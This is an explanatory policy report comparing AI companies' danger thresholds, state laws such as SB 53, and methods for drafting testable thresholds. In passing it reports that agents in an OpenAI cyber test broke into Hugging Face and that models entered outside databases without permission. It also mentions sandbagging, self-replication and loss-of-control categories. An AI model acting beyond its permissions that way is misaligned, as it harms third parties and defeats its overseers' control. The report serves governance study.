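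OpenAI sets no High or Critical level for a model's ability to act alone over long periods, deliberately underperform in tests, copy itself or undermine safeguards. It sets those levels only for abilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that it can measure them well, and it keeps these four on a separate list for further research. They can still trigger requirements. For example, if a model rated High in cybersecurity can also act alone for long periods, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. Google DeepMind does set levels for misalignment, and also for harmful manipulation. Microsoft covers advanced autonomy and xAI covers loss of control, while Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

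### What crossing a threshold requires

At OpenAI, a High rating requires strong safeguards before release and stronger protection for the model's weights. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Meta would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. xAI had conditions for halting release but not development. Microsoft uses its ratings to help decide on safeguards and release.

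Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. Its earlier policies committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it could not. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For non-novel weapons, the company plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can get around those filters, and security for the model weights. For novel weapons, it will extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of requests. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the weights, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

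Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It still commits to delaying development in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the AI research threshold but cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Both cases depend on facts about competitors that Anthropic admits it may not know. An outside evaluator would find it even harder to tell whether the commitment applied.

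### One model under four frameworks

Suppose a company trains a model that helps novices make and spread a known pathogen, finds new software flaws when a security expert directs it, and makes the company's AI research 10% faster.

OpenAI would probably rate this model High in biology, where the definition covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors with "known" threats. The model could not be Critical in cybersecurity, because that rating requires it to work "without human intervention". Whether the model would be High is less clear. The definition's two examples involve "automating" the work, and this model needs an expert. But the word "including" before the examples means that other cases can count, so OpenAI could decide that the model had removed a bottleneck if supervised use let a gang attack many more targets. The model would be below High for speeding up research,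 because a 10% gain looks like much less than the High threshold of a capable assistant for every researcher. OpenAI could release the model with the safeguards it requires for a High rating in biology.

Under Anthropic's policy, the model crosses the non-novel weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The word "deploy" makes this threshold narrower than OpenAI's. If the model had helped only with making the pathogen, OpenAI could still have rated it High, while Anthropic could have placed it below the threshold. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for the software flaws, and 10% is far from a doubling. The model might still cross the loss-of-control threshold if Anthropic let it run much of the company's internal research.

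Microsoft's rating depends on how skilled the people helped by the model are. The model is rated High if it gives meaningful uplift to a "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education. It is rated Critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a "low-skilled actor". Testers who recruited biology students would only have evidence for a High rating, even if people with no training could also have succeeded.

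Google DeepMind's threshold requires uplift that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and the model raises the yearly chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The additional expected harm is 20 deaths a year (10,000 × 0.002). The model meets the threshold if "severe scale" describes the attack, but it may not if the phrase describes the expected harm, because 20 deaths may be too few. Under either reading, an evaluator needs an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which testing the model cannot provide.

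### Companies' verdicts in 2026

OpenAI first gave one of its models a Critical rating in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for a forthcoming model, Astra. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High at most. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also rates the model High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same cyber rating, and UK AISI considers that its own test of both models supports that rating.

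The evidence for the cyber rating came from benchmarks and experts' tests. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent ones. Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In the experts' tests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer behind it, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results are strong evidence of skill, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems without specifying a number, so OpenAI still had to judge whether the results were enough.

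The biology rating was a precaution. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting for the High level, and Astra beat the expert-based thresholds on three of them. It passed one of those three only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised its score on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%, compared with the experts' 80%. Astra fell short on all four tests of biological design, which OpenAI uses for the Critical level. For example, it scored at most 0.45 at predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, below the threshold of 0.75 that OpenAI had set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

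OpenAI stopped only some of its work on Astra. It had already paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After 7 August it also suspended work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described the company's largest planned training run as on hold while smaller ones continued. The large run restarted on 28 August. Whether this satisfied the requirement to "halt further development" depends on when the requirement began. If it began on 1 September, when OpenAI settled on the Critical rating, the company had already described the safeguards it considered sufficient. If it began when OpenAI could no longer rule the rating out, the continued work is harder to reconcile with the requirement.

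Anthropic has separate biology thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the non-novel threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the novel threshold. These judgments are compatible because a model can tutor a science graduate well long before it can replace a world-leading weapons specialist. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with the judgment on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

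In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold then in force, but noted that ruling out that a model had met it was becoming harder and more subjective. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company placed that model below the current threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day later Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

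Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The threshold describes the company's research as a whole, so it can be crossed before any particular model is responsible. The threshold gives early warning, but an official deciding whether one model may be released cannot use it directly. It is also difficult to compare with OpenAI's finding that Astra is below High in self-improvement, because that finding concerns a single finished model.

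Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. The company's policy allows it to pause even when none of the policy's listed conditions applies.

### A comparison of twelve frameworks

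Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored all twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it supervises its own decisions. One was whether the company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Others concerned internal audits and a senior officer responsible for risk.

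Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall with known methods. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was widest for supervision, at 75% against 20%, although other industries have long experience of supervision. For risk analysis, even the combined best practices scored only 39%.

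Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, the result most relevant to definitions. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers outside their existing categories. Phrases such as "may consider" left many companies free to decide later whether to pause. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

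These scores, like those given to company policies in 2023, measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. Scoring also required judgement, although the researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so that others can check them. The standard is open to dispute too. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the earlier paper on which the criteria are based, and a company might reasonably doubt that methods from nuclear power suit a technology that changes every few months.

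Anthropic received the highest score for a policy it has since replaced. The new policy would probably lose points because it no longer lists required safeguards in advance, but it could gain some for its regular public risk reports and provisions for outside review.

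## What follows when each company uses its own definition

When companies define danger differently, two models with the same abilities can get different treatment. Cyberattacks are the clearest case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic handle them. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm would result, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. A model that automates attacks on well-protected targets would reach OpenAI's High level, but it could stay below Google DeepMind's threshold if, for example, few criminals could get access to it.

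An official who used the companies' own ratings to pick models for closer study would test OpenAI's model and might skip the other two. OpenAI would get more scrutiny for having written the stricter definition. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, but its policy does not commit it to any particular safeguard if the results are bad.

### Results that nobody can compare

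Companies often use internal tests that outsiders can't repeat to check whether their models have reached their thresholds. If one company reports that its model has reached a threshold and another reports that its model has not, the difference may come from the models, the tests or the definitions.

Anterola and colleagues try to solve this by converting the companies' wording into a common unit, the expected extra harm per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They also apply a factor for how the company releases the model, which is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove its safeguards.

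Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs the victims $2 million, and a model raises the success rate from 5% to 8%. The extra harm is $60 million a year (1,000 × 0.03 × $2 million). If only vetted customers can use the model, and criminals can therefore use it in only a tenth of their attempts, the extra harm is $6 million. In this invented example, a company that rates harm and one that rates ability can disagree about the same model without either making a mistake.

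The method produced only rough numbers for cyberattacks. The researchers started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose the success rates and release factors themselves as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. For AI research, they proposed a threshold based on the pace of progress, which they think already covers the wording of all three companies. Better drafting could therefore remove some of the differences between companies, but a numerical threshold for biological weapons would need more evidence.

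The industry has begun to build some shared measures. The Frontier Model Forum, set up by leading AI companies, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale resembles the one security specialists use for software flaws and takes into account what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. The scale would help evaluators compare safeguard failures, but it does not define which models are dangerous enough to need safeguards.

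### Thresholds that move as models approach them

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and has the strongest reason to do so when one of its models is about to cross it. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the exact threshold for later. The company dropped the category in February 2026 without having set one. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes how models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission in the year after SB 53 passed in September 2025.

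A company can also change the safeguards attached to a threshold. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with deep access to the company's systems. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

A company that changes a threshold when it has to apply it may be acting in good faith, because that is when it learns most about the threshold. Some turn out to be hard to apply, as Anthropic found with AI research. But an outsider who sees only the old and new wording can't tell whether the company was fixing a flawed threshold or avoiding one its model would have crossed. It would help if the company also published how the model scored under the old wording.

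### Clauses about rivals

Several companies have reserved the right to weaken their models' safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. They justify this by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent little harm while driving away customers.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

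Anthropic's version has changed more. The 2023 policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote said Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Its rationale was that this would add little risk, but it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Since February 2026, competitors' behaviour has shaped the whole policy, because Anthropic now regards safety as "a collective action problem".

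Google DeepMind likewise wrote in its 2025 framework that its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Such clauses could spread weak safeguards from one company to another. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a second could lower its protections to just above that level, and a third with a similar clause could do the same. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far each company can lower its protections, but the least cautious company still sets the baseline. That baseline may be low. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.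 However, a rival with weak practices matters under OpenAI's clause only if it also has a model with the relevant dangerous ability.

Small increases in risk also add up. If five companies each relax their safeguards because doing so raises the existing risk by only 4%, together they raise it by about a fifth. The assumption that criminals will use only the weaker model is often doubtful, because models have different strengths and a second one is useful when the first fails or blocks an account.

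The marginal argument is sometimes right. If anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping filters on another one probably does little to reduce that danger. But the company has to judge how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards hold, and it has a stake in the answer. A government body that has tested both models is better placed to judge.

### What a state can enforce

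California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but amendments folded this into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers, and required a state department to send the legislature recommended changes each year. The law therefore describes the catastrophes to avoid, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, but each company decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous.

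A company's framework might promise extra safeguards for any model that gives novices meaningful help with a known pathogen. The attorney general can act if the company never publishes the framework, if it releases a model without the safeguards after its tests show meaningful help, or if it makes materially misleading statements about its compliance. But the state can't penalise the company for leaving help to experts out of its threshold, because the law doesn't require companies to include it. Companies also have a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise carries more legal risk than a phrase such as "may consider".

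Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than its *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under California's SB 53. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for the law and treats its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. A company that broke a stricter voluntary policy would not automatically break the law, but it could still be liable for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

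The legal document may not commit a company to much. METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies to adapt, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it does not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels" or even fully complies with the rules.

Violations are also hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers and require companies to report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers must review their frameworks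 every year and publish a report on a model's capabilities before releasing it. A company can still weaken a threshold, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

According to an analysis in Lawfare, SB 53 makes a few developers' existing practices compulsory and forces others, such as xAI, to disclose more than they had before.

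The Carnegie report supports this approach. Singer and colleagues argue that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. Under what the report calls "trust but verify", companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check both the claims and whether the practices work. The report recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate and assess AI, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. According to the report, the choice of how much detail frameworks must contain will also shape the law's effect for years.

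Evaluators could learn more by testing whether a company's practices work than by checking whether the company kept its word. If they find that a model well below the company's threshold still gives an attacker serious help, that is evidence that the threshold is too high. But under SB 53, the state would have to persuade the company to lower the threshold or ask the legislature to act.

### The case for variety

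Companies have a good case for defining danger themselves, at least for a while, because they know their own models best. They see training data, internal tests and months of staff use before anyone outside sees the model, and they employ most of the relevant technical experts. This is a strong reason to let them help design tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable, since outsiders would bear most of the harm. Companies also know less than governments do about who might attempt an attack.

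The science is also unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist yet. It said that even cyber and CBRN abilities lack agreed methods of evaluation. It worried most that Congress could override state laws quickly, while the evaluation methods and qualified assessors that a federal system needs would take years to develop. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

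Differences between companies' definitions have been useful in at least one case. If the government had adopted Anthropic's list of thresholds as the national standard in February 2026, there would have been no cyber threshold when OpenAI assessed Astra that summer. OpenAI had kept its own cyber threshold, so it had a published level to judge the model against and rules for what to do if the model reached it.

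That example supports having several definitions, but people can learn from the differences only if they can compare the results. If two companies use different thresholds and different secret tests, nobody finds out which threshold works better. A government could let each company set its own threshold and still require every company to run a few of the same tests and report the scores.

The risk of locking in a mistake also depends on the kind of standard. A rule that replaced every company's definition would spread any error to all of them. Anterola and colleagues instead propose a minimum and a shared way of measuring it. If the government set the minimum too low, more careful companies could still choose stricter thresholds. If it set the minimum too high, the error would affect everyone until somebody corrected it, so there would need to be a way to revise the minimum.

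Some companies have asked for more than transparency. In a June proposal, Anthropic (2026) said that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to set the standards and keep authority over them, but to build on the industry's existing practices. Large companies may find such rules easier to afford than smaller competitors.

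Others want the companies to have a smaller role. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups urged Senate leaders to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. Three bills now before Congress would create a federal regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

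### A common government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal that circulated in November, would take the definition of danger away from companies altogether. It is unsigned, so readers can't tell which politician or organisation is behind it. Its main complaint is that nuclear facilities are sorted into hazard categories with matching safeguards, while AI has no common way to identify a dangerous model and no agreed protections for one.

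Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do in large banks, and would have full access to models and facilities. The proposal also includes stricter testing and liability for military AI.

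One of the two models for the scale is the Energy Department's system, which sorts nuclear facilities into three categories by how far the harm from an accident could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only close to the material. Staff can do much of the sorting by comparing the amount of radioactive material in a building with published limits. AI has no comparable measure. Training compute is as easy to count, but it is only a proxy for danger.

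Biosafety levels are a closer match. They are four sets of laboratory precautions, and experts choose between them by judging how easily an organism spreads, how severe the disease is, whether there is a treatment, and what the laboratory plans to do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US guidance allowed routine diagnostic work at level 2 but called for level 3 to grow the virus. Similarly, a model might need different protections when the public uses it than when a few vetted researchers do. Biosafety levels are useful without a numerical formula, so the lack of evidence for a number in biology doesn't rule out a scale based on expert judgement.

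Biosafety levels mainly protect against accidents inside closed laboratories, while AI companies make money by giving customers access to their models. A similar scale for AI would therefore suit protecting model weights and controlling internal use better than it would suit public release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer contain the model. Models also change faster than organisms, since they can become more capable after release when someone connects them to better tools, so an AI rating would need far more frequent review than a pathogen's.

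Six months is probably enough for a first cyber scale, since there are real incidents to test it against. It looks too short for biological weapons, because there are no comparable AI incidents or agreed tests. A provisional scale could still be better than none if the agencies made clear which levels were based on evidence and which on judgement.

The proposal leaves the hardest drafting to those agencies. It calls for hazard levels but doesn't describe any of them, or specify whether examiners could stop a release. It also switches from hazard to risk when it promises stronger protection for "riskier" models. Its best idea is that someone other than the developer should decide how much danger is too much. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view of the problem in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first gap they list in Britain's rules is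 the lack of a definition of the harms and acceptable risks.

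## Writing a danger threshold that can be tested

If a government defines danger itself instead of leaving the definition to companies, evaluators must be able to check a model against that definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises policymakers to start from the outcome they want and design thresholds to fit it. For a dangerous ability, this means the drafter first names the harm and its size, then describes how a model would contribute, states the ability that would make this likely, chooses something testers can observe, and sets a score with a safety margin.

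Skipping a step makes a threshold hard to defend. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI defines severe harm but does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition, so a critic who thinks a threshold is too high can't tell whether OpenAI expects little harm below it or is willing to accept more harm.

The example in this section is a ransomware attack on hospitals, in which criminals lock the hospitals' data and demand payment. Its numbers are invented.

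### Naming the harm

Governments disagree about how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured. An attack that killed 200 hospital patients would be catastrophic under California's definition but not Britain's. The choice of threshold affects every later step, because a model would have to help criminals attack many hospitals at once to contribute to 1,000 deaths.

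California's SB 53, reproduced on the legal research site CounselStack, defines "catastrophic risk" by the size of the harm and how a model contributes to it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same words in the amended version published by the New York State Senate. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators replaced their original definition with California's. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, instead lists four "systemic risks" that every signatory must assess.

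| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale; no figures |
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials |
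| Cyberattacks | Attacks by the model without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer's or user's control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |
| Public information | Excluded if a source other than a foundation model offers it in similar form | No exclusion in the list |

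The state laws have a large gap for cyberattacks. Suppose an unskilled gang asks a model what to do at each stage of the hospital attack, follows its instructions, and 60 patients die. The attack probably falls outside the definition because the gang supervised it throughout, though it would count if the model had carried it out alone. The EU list covers both cases.

The state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that helped with 500 separate attacks costing $10 million each would contribute to $5 billion in damage without any one attack reaching the threshold. Only deaths, serious injuries and property losses count, and in New York a fall in share prices is not a property loss. Both laws apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out a small model built to redesign viruses. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges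 in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

The exclusion for public information is sensible in principle. It covers only sources "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. But much of a model's help comes from finding scattered facts, putting them in order and working out why an attempt failed. Lawyers could dispute whether a plan assembled from forty papers was already public "in a substantially similar form".

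The EU list has no casualty figure, so each company has to decide what "significantly lowering the barriers" means. The chairs who led the drafting for the European Commission also said they understood systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, a dangerous ability could stop counting as a systemic risk once models well behind the leaders had it, even though it would be just as harmful.

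Elected officials should decide how many deaths make a catastrophe, because no measurement can settle the question. An earlier version of SB 53 used more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, before legislators chose 50 deaths or serious injuries. For the hospital example, the drafter keeps California's figure of 50, includes attacks that people direct, and counts a linked series of attacks as one.

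### From the harm to an ability

The drafter also has to decide what probability of harm to allow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set numerical limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

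Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to directly determine whether a company may release a model. They recommend using a risk limit to help set a capability threshold, then relying mainly on that threshold. For example, the risk limit might be that no single model may raise the yearly chance of the hospital disaster by more than one percentage point.

The next step is to describe who attacks, whom they attack and how. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for a range of cyberattacks, from phishing for money to state espionage. For each attack, it estimates the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI, and then the risk if all of them use it fully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the first estimate can come from how often such events happened in the past, incident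 reports, and review by specialists.

Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Company thresholds also often don't specify who the attacker is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a threshold for models that can automate attacks on well-protected targets, which doesn't specify whether a novice could use the model this way or only an expert.

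In the hospital example, the attackers are small gangs with ordinary computer skills. They can already buy a stolen password and get onto one computer, but most get no further because they don't know how to take over the rest of the network. A model that writes better phishing emails would help them with something they can already do. The concern is a model that can guide an unskilled person from access to one computer to control of a hospital-sized network.

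The drafter can use the limit on risk to work out how much of this ability is too much. Suppose 50 gangs try each year and 2% succeed without AI, so there is one successful attack a year. Hospitals contain most attacks, and specialists estimate that 1 in 100 successful ones causes a disaster of the size the drafter chose. The yearly chance of disaster is then about 1% (50 × 0.02 × 0.01). A model that raised the success rate to 4% would raise the yearly chance by about one percentage point, to 2%, which is the largest increase the limit permits. The drafter should therefore treat a model as dangerous if it raises the gangs' success rate by more than two percentage points.

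This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 200 gangs try each year instead of 50, the permitted rise shrinks to half a percentage point. A developer making these estimates also has a reason to make them low, as Koessler and colleagues warn. But if a government publishes the limit and the assumptions before testing starts, specialists can challenge each number, and nobody can quietly decide afterwards that a bad result was acceptable.

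### Choosing an indicator and a score

Evaluators can't experiment on real hospitals, but they could build a practice network like a hospital's and have volunteers with ordinary computer skills try to take it over, some with the model and some without. A written test of the model's hacking knowledge would be much cheaper, but a high score would not show that the model could help an unskilled person carry out a whole attack.

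A trial like this needs many volunteers because success is rare. Evaluators would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Few governments would pay for a trial that large for every new model.

Evaluators can run a smaller trial if they score an earlier stage. Suppose 20% of volunteers without the model gain an administrator's account, and a tenth of those go on to take over the network, which gives the overall success rate of 2%. If the model helps only with gaining the account, an overall rate of 4% means that 40% of volunteers gain it. Evaluators need only about 80 people in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. They should also record how many volunteers take over the network, because scoring only the earlier stage would understate the danger of a model that helped with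 both.

At 40%, the model would already have reached the limit on risk, so the threshold has to be lower. The EU Code requires companies to apply their risk tiers with a safety margin that accounts for abilities that improve after the test, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The hospital trial has similar weaknesses, because volunteers might have a week where a gang has months, and customers may later connect the model to better tools. If earlier models' scores typically rose by about a quarter in the months after a test, a threshold of 30% would allow for an increase to 37.5%.

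The drafter can now write that a model is dangerous if, with its safeguards off, at least 30% of people with ordinary computer skills using it gain an administrator's account on the practice network within a week. Two evaluators could still get different results because they recruited different people, but they would not have to agree on what "significant" means.

### How to state the increase

Many definitions use words such as "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. Suppose a model raises an unskilled gang's chance of completing the hospital attack from 2% to 6%. An evaluator could call that significant because the chance has tripled, or insignificant because it has risen by only four percentage points. In 50 attempts, the gangs can expect three successes instead of one.

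These all describe relative danger, or marginal risk, which is what the model adds. Absolute danger is the total, in this case the gang's 6% success rate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure.

Suppose another model raises expert gangs' chance of success from 40% to 60%. Only five such gangs try each year, so they can expect one more success a year. The table shows how the wording of the threshold would affect each model.

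| A model is dangerous if it... | Helps novices (2% to 6%) | Helps experts (40% to 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| at least doubles the chance of success | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| adds at least 10 percentage points | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| gives attackers at least an even chance | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| adds at least two successful attacks a year | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| gives "significant uplift" | Unclear | Unclear |

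A threshold based on multiples works badly when the baseline is tiny. Going from one chance in a million to three in a million is also a tripling, but hardly anyone would restrict a model for that. A threshold in percentage points avoids this problem but doesn't account for how many people will try. The number of extra attacks is the closest measure of harm, but calculating it requires estimating how many people will try, and the model itself may change that number. If easy help led 100 unskilled gangs to try instead of 50, they would succeed six times a year rather than three, although the model's test results would be the same.

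The most practical wording is probably a rise in percentage points for a named group of people, with the size of the rise calculated from the expected number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues also use percentage points in their example of a risk limit. The model that helps novices is clearly dangerous under the two-point limit in the hospital example.

"Significant" is also ambiguous, because most readers take it to mean large, while statisticians use it to mean unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose 50 volunteers try the attack with the model and three succeed, while one of another 50 succeeds without it. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but if the model made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the model group about 31% of the time. A company could truthfully report "no significant uplift" from this trial, and a legislator might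 easily take that to mean the model was safe.

### What to compare the model with

The verdict also depends on the baseline. The model that gives novices a 6% chance of success adds four percentage points compared with having no AI. If a rival has already released a model that gives them a 5% chance, the new model adds only one point. The same model would be dangerous by the first comparison and acceptable by the second.

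A baseline that includes the latest models can let danger build up in small steps. Suppose each of four successive models raises the gangs' success rate by two percentage points over the best model before it. None exceeds the limit, but together they raise the success rate from 2% to 10%, and the yearly chance of a hospital disaster from about 1% to about 5%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

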